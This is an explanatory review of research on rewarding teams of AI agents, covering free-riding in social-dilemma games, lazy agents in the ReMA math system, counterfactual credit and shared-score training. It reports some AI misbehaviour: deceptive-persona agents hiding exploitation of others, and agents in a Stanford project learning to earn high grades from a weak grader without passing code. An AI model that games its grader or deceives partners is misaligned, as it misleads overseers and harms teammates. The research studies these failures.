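Suppose each agent's reward includes a penalty for the tokens, or units of text, that it reads and writes. An extra check adds 0.10 to the team's score, but the tokens it uses reduce the checking agent's reward by 0.04. If the agent receives the full team score, checking raises its reward by 0.06. If it receives a quarter of the score, checking earns it only 0.025, less than the 0.04 penalty, so it skips a check that would benefit the team.

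The developer could give each agent the full score or split the token penalty the same way as the score. Splitting the penalty makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own tokens were wasted. With the full score, if either of two agents could do the check, each gets 0.10 when its teammate does it and 0.06 when it does the check itself. Each then has an incentive to leave the check to the other, even though both get more from one check than from none. A penalty greater than the tokens' worth to the developer would also make agents skip useful work, however the score is shared.

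### Playing with unfamiliar partners

Another objection to group rewards is that agents trained together can overfit to their co-players, learning habits that work only with those particular teammates. This could happen in the Cleanup experiments, where agents settled into fixed roles, and which agent took which role changed from run to run. Suppose six runs each produced two cleaners and four pickers, and a developer built a new team by taking one agent at random from each run. If the agents kept their roles, only 33% of such teams would have exactly two cleaners, and 35% would have one or none, so many teams would do badly even though no agent was defecting.

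Micah Carroll and colleagues found this kind of failure in 2019 in a two-player cooking game with a shared score. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with them but much worse with people, whose habits they had never encountered. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues reduced the problem by training an agent with many different partners, including unskilled ones. Mixing members during training can therefore make cooperation more robust, although mixing weakens cooperation when selection relies on assortment.

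Unfamiliar partners may also be selfish. Guo and colleagues combined agents trained on a common reward with agents trained on their individual rewards. In the open Harvest field, one selfish agent was enough to severely cut the others' returns, because it took the last apples in each patch while the cooperators held back. When the apples were in two separate rooms, it took more than one selfish agent to do that much damage, because a lone one had trouble finding its way into the second room after stripping the first.

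In the Harvest game that Willis and colleagues used, an agent always collected more apples by behaving selfishly, no matter how many others cooperated. The cooperators had learned restraint under a shared reward, and their restraint left more apples for the selfish agents. If a developer copied whichever agents collected the most apples, the selfish ones would spread.

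## Populations of agents that copy successful strategies

Selfish strategies could also spread among people who use AI assistants, because users can copy the set-up of anyone who seems to be doing better. Willis and colleagues simulated this in a 2026 study of hundreds of agents. Each simulated user picks a language model and tells it to be either collective or selfish. Users keep whatever their own assistant earns, so "collective" refers to the instruction and not to a team reward.

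### How users play and copy

The researchers asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for three games. They worded each instruction in four ways, using terms such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for one instruction and "selfish" and "opportunistic" for another. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game.

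Each game lasts 20 rounds, and a program sees how many others cooperated in the last round but not which ones. The first game is the public goods game with k = 2. In the collective-risk game, every member receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 either way. In the common-pool game, each member takes either its equal share of a stock or half of that share, and the remainder regrows. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes half a share but runs out permanently if everyone takes a full share.

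There are 512 users. In each generation they play in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64 until everyone has played about four games. Each user then looks at one random other user and copies that user's model and instruction with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength of selection. At β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer half the time. Even a user with the lowest possible payoff copies a peer with the highest only 73% of the time. Selection is therefore gentle, but it acts for 2,000 generations. There is also a 0.25% chance per generation that a user's instruction flips at random, and the same chance that its model changes.

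The results are averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |

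In the public goods game, this welfare scale equals the share of all choices that were contributions. In groups of four, 65% of choices were contributions although only 40% of users were collective, so selfish programs must have contributed at least 42% of the time. For example, a typical selfish program from Claude contributes nothing in the first two rounds and the last one, but in between it sometimes contributes if at least two others just did. In groups of 64, by contrast, collective users made up 11% of the population but only 4% of choices were contributions, so most collective programs had stopped contributing.

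Large groups did worse in the collective-risk game than their 23% score suggests. The worst outcome is falling one contributor short, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores 24%. A group of four that does the same scores only 14%, so the 57% there reflects cooperation. Collective programs did badly at both sizes partly because they contributed too much. Once half the group is contributing, the others can earn more by not contributing, at no risk.

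### Do lucky groups explain the difference?

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. A small group formed at random sometimes consists entirely of collective users. If such groups do much better than others, users may copy their members even though collective users in mixed groups earn less than selfish ones.

All-collective groups are far more common at the smaller size. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of four is all-collective, compared with one in about 18 billion billion groups of 64. At the 40% share that evolved in the public goods game, about 13 of the 512 groups of four in each generation would be all-collective. A run with groups of 64 forms only about 64,000 groups, so it would almost certainly never produce an all-collective one.

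But lucky groups alone can't give contributors an advantage. Suppose some users always contribute and the rest never do. Random grouping gives both types the same groupmates on average, so a contributor still loses 1 − k/n per round. Smaller groups reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it, as the two terms of the Price equation show. When half the users contribute, the between-group term is +0.06 and the within-group term is −0.19 in groups of four, compared with +0.004 and −0.25 in groups of 64.

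Uniform groups matter much more if programs respond to one another. Suppose that collective programs contribute in the first round and then continue only while every other member does, and that selfish programs never contribute. Over 20 rounds, a collective program in an all-collective group of four earns 40. A selfish program in its place would earn 21.5, because the others would stop after one round. In any other group, the collective program loses just 0.5 by having contributed once. If p is the share of collective users, being collective pays on average when

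18.5 × p³ > 0.5 × (1 − p³),

or when p exceeds 30%. In groups of 64, the same calculation requires p to exceed 95%.

Gemini's collective programs were fairly close to this strict rule. Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that keeps contributing as long as one other member did. A free-rider grouped with three programs following that looser rule earns 50, more than the 40 it would get by contributing. Collective users of Gemini were the most common collective type in groups of four, at 17% of the population, compared with 13% for Claude and 9% for GPT.

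So the explanation by Willis and colleagues works better if it rests on reciprocity rather than luck, and one of their checks supports this reading. They raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which averages out lucky groupings, and no collective share moved by more than two percentage points. They conclude that their results hold at different levels of mixing, but mixing was complete in both versions because groups formed at random and dissolved after each game. The check therefore couldn't show what less mixing would do.

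Random groups also rule out the process in Traulsen and Nowak's model, which needs groups that persist and split.

### Results depend on how strongly users copy success

Random changes of instruction would by themselves keep the collective share near 50%. A share of 40% therefore means that selection worked mildly against collective users, even in groups of four. If being collective had paid, stronger selection would have raised the share, but it did the opposite:

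| β, groups of 4 | Collective users, public goods | Welfare, public goods | Collective users, common pool | Welfare, common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53% | 71% | 61% | 83% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% | 56% | 91% |
| 4 | 18% | 49% | 12% | 94% |

In the common-pool game, welfare rose as collective users nearly disappeared. Selfish users of Gemini made up 87% of the population at β = 4, and their programs manage a shared stock well in small groups. In a group of four, one member that takes a full share lowers the next round's stock by 16%, enough for that member to detect the damage and be harmed by it. The drop is 0.8% in a group of 64. At that size, even groups made up entirely of Gemini's collective programs reached only about half of the possible welfare.

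A user's instruction is a poor predictor of what the assistant does. In the common-pool game, programs written for the word "collective" were more like the selfish programs than like those written for its three synonyms.

### Pairs, where a defector can't hide

Language models have done better in two-player games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then let higher-earning strategies spread in populations of 12. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies were the most likely to take over in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies were in the other two. But when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of moves flipped by accident, aggressive strategies took over in as many as 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected if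 payoffs had made no difference.

Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict with the collapse that Willis and colleagues found, and suggests that the selection method or population size might explain it. The number of players in each game seems at least as likely an explanation, because an agent that stops cooperating in a pair punishes only the partner that defected, while in an anonymous group it also punishes those who contributed.

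*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) reports the same contrast for deception. Agents with a deceptive persona used messages to hide their continued exploitation of others. They died out in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator could withhold help from a particular partner, but benefited in the public goods game, where nobody could exclude them.

### Comparing earnings inside one group or across many

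In these simulations, users compare themselves with the whole population. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) study comparison within one group in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than the target of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

Five language models played this game in single-model and mixed groups, and the researchers used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation. In a population of six agents, imitation favored Qwen3-235B, which typically contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, imitation at moderate and high risk instead favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always contributed exactly its fair share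 of 20.

Suppose one Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents at p = 0.9 and contributes nothing in the last round, so the group misses the target by 2 units. Qwen's expected payoff is 2.2 units and each Gemini agent's is 2.0, so Qwen does best within the group. But agents in an all-Gemini group keep 20 units each, far more than Qwen. With a single group, the between-group term of the Price equation is zero, so selection depends only on the within-group comparison, which favors Qwen.

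Selection within one group also lowered success. At p = 0.9, the group reached its target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. Selection favored a different model once the population had seven or eight agents, just above the size of one group. This result is fragile, because the favored models changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the models. At low risk, selection favored Qwen at both population sizes.

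### Repeated play combined with a rival team

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, kept agents in lasting teams. They tested a theory about people, which holds that repeated interaction and competition between groups produce more cooperation together than either does alone. Six copies of one model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas under three conditions:

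- With repeated play only, each agent played all five others and aimed for the highest personal score.
- With group competition only, two teams of three played each other, and each agent aimed for the highest team score.
- With both, each agent played teammates and rivals, and aimed for the highest team and personal scores.

The table shows how often agents cooperated, with the rate for the first move against a new opponent in parentheses.

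| Model | Repeated play only | Group competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14b | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

The results for Qwen3 and Phi4 fit the theory, but those for Cogito do not. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well, since it gave worse answers to questions about the rules and its opponents. It also treated teammates and rivals in much the same way.

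The overall rates overstate the case for the theory, because agents in the competition-only condition never met a teammate, while six of the 15 matches in the combined condition were between teammates. If Phi4 still cooperated with rivals only 13% of the time, and matches were equally long, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would account for the whole rise to 43%. Such a rise would reflect loyalty to a team, which matters for free-riding, but it wouldn't show that rivalry and repetition reinforce each other.

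First moves are better evidence, because the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team until the second round. But in the combined condition two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent made more sense than when every opponent was a rival. The experiment also had no condition in which teammates shared a goal without a rival team, so it can't separate the effect of rivalry from that of the shared goal. The team goal was only a sentence in the prompt, and nobody trained or copied the agents according to their team's score.

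### Evolving what agents find rewarding

An earlier experiment did use team scores for selection. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) combined reinforcement learning with evolution in populations of 50 agents, which played Cleanup and Harvest five at a time. Each agent learned from its own apples plus an inner reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from what all five players had recently earned. An agent could therefore come to find other players' success rewarding. Evolution changed the inner reward more slowly than learning changed an agent's behavior.

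In the basic version, every agent had its own reward network, and evolution favored agents that collected more apples themselves. The researchers either grouped agents at random or matched them by how cooperative they had recently been. In Cleanup, for instance, they ranked agents by how much each had cleaned and grouped those with similar ranks.

With random grouping, inner rewards did not help in Cleanup, where agents collected almost nothing, and helped only moderately in Harvest. With both inner rewards and matching, agents did very well in both games. Matching without inner rewards was no better than the baseline, probably because agents that learn only from their own apples keep relearning to free-ride, regardless of their partners. Matching works only when agents have a lasting trait to be matched on, which the inner reward provided.

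The researchers measured cleaning directly, so agents couldn't fake the signal used for this matching. If agents had reported their own cooperativeness, a free-rider could have entered a good group by deception, as parasitic Cape honeybees do.

Wang and colleagues then removed the need for matching. They evolved reward networks as a separate population and gave all five players in a game the same one. They scored each reward network by the group's total apples, but still scored the network controlling each player's behavior by that player's own apples. Even with random grouping, these agents did as well as the matched ones.

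All five players shared one inner reward, and selection also acted on the group's total, but sharing the reward may have been enough on its own. When all five players carry the same reward network, their average individual score is the group's total divided by five, so selecting on either gives the same result, as in Muir's remark about cages of clones. The players' behavior networks still differed and continued to mix freely, so a developer might be able to standardize what agents value without making the agents identical.

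The evolved inner rewards also differed between games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network evolved two components with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way to discourage others from taking too much. In both games, agents could see exactly what everyone else earned, which would rarely be true outside a simulation.

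### Mixing, and what team pay would add

Of these experiments, only the one by Wang and colleagues directly compares random grouping with assortment among learning agents. When selection was individual, the agents succeeded only with assortment. For language models, the nearest evidence comes from networks, where agents keep the same neighbors. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents with evolving prompts played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 generations. Cooperation survived on every network, but its stability depended heavily on who was connected to whom.

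Some randomness can help cooperation if it makes groups differ. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which groups split and compete with their neighbors. In this model, more random splitting makes groups differ more, which raises the level of cooperation. Willis and colleagues reshuffled all the agents after each game, which left no time for such differences to build up.

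None of the language-model experiments described so far pays users by their group's result. The framework of Willis and colleagues would make this easy to test, because the only change needed is to give every member of a group its average payoff before users compare earnings. A simple version of the public goods game shows what to expect. Suppose users either always or never contribute, and let d be the average payoff advantage of contributors on the 0-to-1 scale. Copying and random changes of instruction then balance when the share of contributors, p, satisfies

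p(1 − p) × tanh(βd/2) = 0.0025 × (2p − 1).

Under individual rewards, d is negative and contributors fall to about 2% of users at either group size. Under team rewards, d is 1/n, because each contributor raises its group's average by that much. At β = 1, contributors would make up about 98% of users in groups of four and 77% in groups of 64, even with complete mixing. Quadrupling the strength of selection would raise the share in groups of 64 to about 93%, whereas stronger selection reduced cooperation under individual rewards. Real programs respond to one another, so the exact numbers would differ, but this reversal in the effect of selection would be a clear sign that the reward rule was responsible.

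Some evidence suggests that selecting whole groups suppresses defection among language models. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues, *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, in which prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. Combining team-level rewards with imitation between individuals would be a different test, because a free-rider in a successful group would still look worth copying.

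Such an experiment would also need a version without selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to vary the prompts of agents that solved arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even when survival was random. The change was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may change prompts in a consistent direction. Selection also changed behavior that the payment rule didn't cover. In a market that charged agents for each token they wrote, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although wrong answers earned no more than right ones. A team score could have similar side effects, so researchers would need to measure more than the score.

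## Two-agent reasoning teams in which one partner stops working

Most of the language-model agents described so far followed prompts or programs, and nobody retrained their models. Developers can also train the models with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on the team's result. If all members receive the same reward and effort carries no penalty, no member can gain by free-riding. Yet in ReMA, a two-agent system for solving math problems, one partner largely stopped working.

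### How ReMA trains two agents on one result

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a planner, which breaks the problem down and reviews progress, and a solver, which does the calculations. In the multi-turn version, the two take turns until the planner declares the problem finished. One language model plays both roles under different instructions.

For each problem, the system makes a group of attempts and rewards each one according to its final answer. Training then compares the attempts:

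advantage = (attempt's reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and half the attempts succeed, each successful attempt has an advantage of +1 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1. Training makes the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. Every turn in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a blank reply can get as much credit as the calculation that solved the problem.

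In the simplest version, the planner and solver were separate copies of a model and each spoke once. Pairs built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.1% on seven math benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for one agent trained alone. Training on longer conversations raised test accuracy by about five percentage points. But under some limits on the length and number of turns, the agents repeated themselves at length or sent empty replies.

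### The solver goes quiet

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one ReMA agent often comes to dominate while the other contributes little. In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the whole calculation but overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The solver replied with a blank and then repeated the wrong answer.

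To measure such laziness, Zhang and colleagues estimated the influence of a turn by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. The solver's influence rose slightly at the start of training and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. On a test of 500 problems, the trained pair solved 372 (74.4%), three fewer than the untrained pair.

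They also told the trained planner to leave the final calculation to the solver, and told the solver never to reply with a blank. The score rose to 75.6%. This resembles the test proposed earlier for distinguishing defection from credit failure, which is to make the idle agent contribute and check whether its reward falls. The reward didn't fall here, which fits a credit failure, although a gain of six problems could easily be chance.

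Wan and colleagues had seen another kind of idleness in a test where the planner could break a problem down, rewrite it or do nothing. A planner built on a 1-billion-parameter model soon settled on doing nothing, because this avoided penalties for badly formatted output. The solver in the multi-turn system gained no comparable benefit from sending blanks.

### Is the shared reward to blame?

Zhang and colleagues blame a detail of the training objective. ReMA averages the training signal over the exchanges in each attempt so that long conversations don't dominate. Each exchange in an attempt with T exchanges therefore has a weight of 1/T. Their argument runs as follows:

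1. At some point in a conversation, the solver can either send a blank, which leads to an attempt with two exchanges, or do the calculation, which leads to one with six.
2. Both attempts reach the correct answer and have the same advantage, A.
3. Training strengthens the blank reply in proportion to A/2 and the calculation in proportion to A/6.
4. The blank reply therefore gets three times as much reinforcement, unless the signal before averaging is at least three times as strong for the calculation.

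They found that attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer exchanges during the first 20 training steps.

But this argument doesn't hold for failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalizes short failures less than long ones, but their formula implies that it penalizes short ones more. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed.

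Suppose half of all attempts at a problem succeed, but the success rate is 80% after a good plan and 20% after a bad one, whatever the solver does. The average advantage after a good plan is then 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training pushes the blank reply up by 0.3 but the calculation up by only 0.1. After a bad plan, training pushes the blank reply down by 0.3 and the calculation down by only 0.1. The averaging therefore favors the blank reply after good plans and the calculation after bad ones. If the solver can't tell good plans from bad, the two effects roughly cancel.

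This could still produce a lazy solver, because a plan can look complete but be wrong, as in the ELLIPSE example. But it means the averaging explains fewer cases than the theorem suggests. The shared reward gives the solver no reason to be idle, but it rewards useful and empty turns alike, so it does little to correct a habit of sending blanks. Removing the averaging reduced the problem but didn't end it, which suggests that both the averaging and the uninformative reward contribute.

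### Rewarding influence and allowing restarts

The remedy of Zhang and colleagues has three parts. The first is to stop averaging over exchanges.

The second is a bonus for turns that influence the next one. They hide a turn from the model and calculate how much this changes the probability of what the next agent wrote. A single measurement may depend on the exact wording, so they average it over turns with nearly the same meaning, including turns from other attempts. This requires no extra attempts. (The published formula subtracts in an order that would reward turns for making the next one less likely, which is presumably a slip.)

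An agent can influence its partner without helping, for example by making a confident mistake. The influence bonus therefore has a weight of only 0.1, and the final answer still determines most of the training signal.

The third part lets the solver discard its earlier replies and start again, because longer conversations give it more chances to build on its own mistakes. A restart earns +1 if ignoring the earlier replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the opposite. The model rarely restarted by itself, so the researchers first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart.

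The table shows average accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

| Size of the Qwen model | One agent trained alone | ReMA | ReMA with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The comparison with ReMA may not be entirely fair. Four of the seven ReMA scores behind the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to scores Wan and colleagues reported for the version in which each agent spoke once, and they trained that version on different problems. The training curves are less open to this objection, and they show that with the 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, while training with the remedy remained stable.

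Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time and tested each version on four benchmarks. The full system averaged 50.0%, compared with 47.2% without restarts, 45.0% with the averaging put back and 43.6% without the influence bonus. A single agent averaged 46.2%, so the pair beat it only with both changes aimed at laziness. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, but the order was nearly the same on all four.

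With the remedy, both agents' measured influence grew during training. The agents were trained to increase this measure, so its growth is weak evidence by itself, and the gains in accuracy are more convincing.

### Lazy agents before language models

The term "lazy agent" predates language-model teams. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, used it for a failure they saw when one central learner controlled two players. Once one player learned something useful, the other's exploration tended to interfere with the first player and lower the team's reward, so the second player learned to do little.

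They give the example of two soccer players rewarded for their team's goals. If one becomes a better scorer, the other's shots are worse on average than its teammate's, and it learns to stop shooting. Forcing the weaker player to shoot would lower its reward, at least at first, so the test for defection would wrongly classify it as a defector. It isn't exploiting its teammate, because its shots would lower the team's result as well. Because it has stopped shooting, it no longer gets the practice that might make it a good scorer.

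When the players instead each learned separately from the team's reward, they couldn't tell rewards for their own actions from rewards for things their teammate had done out of sight.

The proposed solution, value decomposition, trains a network to predict the team's future reward as a sum of separate estimates, one for each player:

team value ≈ value of player 1's situation and action + value of player 2's situation and action.

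Each estimate uses only what that player observes. Training corrects the sum of the estimates, and they gradually come to reflect which rewards belong to which player. Across seven two-player tasks, this method did much better than a central learner or separate learners.

It didn't always prevent laziness. In a hard task where players fetched objects through a narrow corridor, one player could still become lazy unless both used the same network. The ReMA agents also share a network but have different instructions. Sunehag and colleagues point out that players that share a network but know their roles behave identically only when they have the same role.

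### How teammates' variation hides an agent's contribution

As in the public goods game, a shared reward becomes a noisier guide to each agent's own actions as the team grows. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) approximates the variance of an agent's training signal in a team of N as

variance from its own actions + (N − 1) × variance from each teammate's actions.

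For example, suppose each of N agents writes one section of a report, and the team's score is the number of sections that pass. A section passes 60% of the time if its writer checks it and 40% if not, so checking adds 0.2 to the team's expected score. If teammates check half the time, the variance of the team's score, given what one agent does, is 0.24 + 0.25(N − 1).

An agent that checks in half its attempts can compare its average reward with and without checking. The last column shows how many attempts it needs for this comparison to have a standard error of 0.1, which is half the size of the effect.

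| Reward | Team size | Standard deviation of reward | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 2 | 0.70 | About 200 |
| Team score | 10 | 1.58 | About 1,000 |
| Team score | 50 | 3.53 | About 5,000 |
| Own section only | Any | 0.49 | About 100 |

A single teammate only doubles the number of attempts, so this noise can't fully explain ReMA's lazy solver. But long conversations create a similar problem within each attempt. With six exchanges, one final reward is the only feedback on 12 messages.

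### Counterfactual credit

Rewarding each writer for its own section works in the report example because the sections are independent. In most teams they aren't, and individual rewards can bring back free-riding. Counterfactual credit is an alternative that works even when members affect one another. It gives an agent

the team's result − the team's result without that agent.

If the agent changes what it does, the second term stays the same, since the agent isn't in it, so the agent's credit changes by exactly as much as the team's result. The agent therefore has the same incentive as under a fully shared reward, which gives a team share well above the one needed to make contributing worthwhile. The subtraction also removes any variation that is the same with and without the agent. In the report example, it removes every other section's result and leaves 1 if the agent's own section passes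 and 0 if it fails. The agent then needs about 100 attempts at any team size.

The second term is harder to calculate in a conversation, because teammates would have written something different without the agent's messages. If the developer deletes those messages but keeps the replies to them, an agent could raise its credit by making its teammates' replies useless without its own messages. To avoid this, the developer has to rerun the rest of the conversation without the agent.

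Doing this for every member of a team of N requires up to N extra results per attempt. If each result takes a full run, a team of ten needs 11 runs instead of one. Crediting individual messages takes even more computation, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the amount increases with the length of the record and the number of messages. Sunehag and colleagues add that calculating such rewards can require knowledge of the system's state that a developer may not have.

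Counterfactual credit has had mixed results with language models, and it seems to help more in larger teams. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), estimating an agent's credit by removing it from the team produced 0.41 times the noise of a shared reward with three agents, and 0.09 times with nine. The lower noise did not improve training with three agents, but with nine, agents trained with a version of counterfactual credit learned faster than those trained with a shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons.

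*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that counterfactual credit, which is calculated by removing one agent, often helped pairs solve math problems, but the gains varied across models and datasets. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), counterfactual credit did slightly worse than a plain shared reward. The workflow was short and structured, so the shared reward may already have been informative enough.

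### Making effort the equilibrium choice

In these systems, working harder doesn't reduce an agent's reward. If agents do pay for their own tokens, incentives matter again. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems*, designed a reward for this case. Several models work on a problem in sequence, and each sees either the previous model's output or all the earlier outputs. Only the last output counts as the team's answer. Each agent receives

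−cost + (ρ/n) × C − P (if C is below B) + γ × c × C/B.

Here C is the score of the final answer, B is the pass mark, and c is the score of the agent's own output. The first term penalizes the agent alone for the resources it uses, such as tokens. The second shares the final score, the third penalizes everyone for failing, and the fourth gives an agent a bonus when both its own output and the team's result are good.

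Liang and colleagues assume that every output scores above zero and that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. They prove that if ρ, P and γ are large enough, the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every agent makes its best choice at every point in the sequence. In that equilibrium, all agents contribute and the team passes.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because one of its conditions is that ρ/n exceeds the marginal cost of improving an output, even at the highest possible quality. The last agent, whose output is the team's answer, then gains from every improvement it can make. The equivalent condition in the public goods game is a multiplier k greater than n, which removes the dilemma.

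The result that everyone contributes also follows partly from the assumption that an output can never score zero. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper that the equilibrium depends on this assumption as well as the reward. However, Zhang and colleagues' solver sent blank outputs.

The experiments used three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When each model saw only the previous output, the trained team scored 95% on grade-school math problems and 75% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 92% and 70% for the best single model. When each model saw everything, the team scored 69% on the general-knowledge test, slightly below the best single model.

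Without the new reward, three copies of Qwen working in sequence got 77% of the math problems right, fewer than the 89% that one copy got alone. With the reward, they got 94%. Much of that gain came from undoing the harm of working in sequence. When the models differed in size, math accuracy was at most 72% with the smallest model last, compared with at least 90% in every other order.

These scores don't measure how hard each model worked, so they don't directly test the equilibrium. None of the rival methods in the main comparison trained a team on a plain shared score. The bonus for an agent's own output could also lead an early agent to write something that scores well by itself but doesn't help the next agent.

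### Credit under a grader that agents can fool

All these methods depend on an accurate score. A student project at Stanford, Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, tested what happens when the score is wrong. Three agents built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model discussed programming problems and submitted code. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model set the reward after reading the discussion and the code, but without seeing the tests the code had to pass.

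Park compared three rules for dividing the reward. Under the first, every agent received the grader's score for the team. Under the second, each agent received counterfactual credit, which was the team's score minus the score with that agent's contribution regenerated. Under the third, the grader graded each agent separately. The table shows results on 50 new problems after training, averaged over five runs.

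| Reward | Code that passed | Grader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Shared score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Grade for each agent | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

A large gap is a sign of reward hacking, in which agents learn to get high grades instead of doing the task. Counterfactual credit nearly eliminated the gap. Park concludes that individual grades made reward hacking worse, because each agent could learn the same style that earns high grades. The gap was larger with individual grades than with a single agent, though the single-agent runs varied a lot. It was no larger than with a shared score.

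Counterfactual credit helped a surprising amount, given that in principle it still rewards agents for raising the grader's score by any means, including fooling the grader. The grader may have given higher scores to discussions that sounded careful. If two agents already sound reassuring, more reassurance from a third adds little to the score and so earns little credit. Alternatively, these teams may have learned less about how to get high grades, since they also received the lowest grades of the three. In that case, more training might widen the gap, although it shrank from 0.10 to 0.03 during the second half of training.

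Park found little sign of free-riding, because replacing one trained agent with an untrained one barely changed the grader's score. But the score could also have stayed about the same if training had taught each agent little that improved it. The project tested only one pair of models on one kind of task, so the size of the effect may differ for other models or tasks.

Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a separate model to grade every turn, to try to get ReMA's idle agent contributing again. Training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking.

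## Language-model teams trained on one shared score

Zhang and colleagues got their lazy solver working again partly by rewarding turns that influenced the other agent. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) made no such adjustments and trained teams of up to nine language-model agents on the team's score, without estimating each member's contribution.

### How Avalon-M1 forms and scores a team

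One agent, the "CEO", reads the task, plans the work and hires up to eight specialists for roles such as data engineer. It can fire specialists and hire replacements during the work. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read everything a teammate has read or written. They all run on the same 120-billion-parameter model, so they differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far.

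For each task, the system makes 16 attempts and adds up the reward each team earns. As in ReMA, everything written in an attempt gets the same advantage, so an idle specialist's messages get as much credit as the code that earned the points.

The shared score has two small exceptions. Agents lose credit for text that contains a faulty tool call, and a team loses reward if the CEO hires fewer specialists than its budget allows. Because of the second penalty, the CEO's willingness to hire isn't evidence that larger teams did better.

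A time limit makes teamwork worthwhile. A team keeps only the reward it has earned when time runs out, so agents working in parallel can earn more than one agent working alone, and an idle specialist wastes time the team could have used. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. The 147 training environments included rebuilding software, betting on sports and running simulated businesses. Most attempts used teams, but a fifth used a single agent.

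### Better teams, or just more text?

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average covers four team sizes, including a single agent, so it mixes better teamwork with better individual work.

Zarov and colleagues then compared the trained model's teams with two other ways of using extra computation. In one, a single agent kept working until it had written as much as the team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and the model picked one of their answers. The first column of results is an average over the 14 benchmarks on which they tested all four set-ups.

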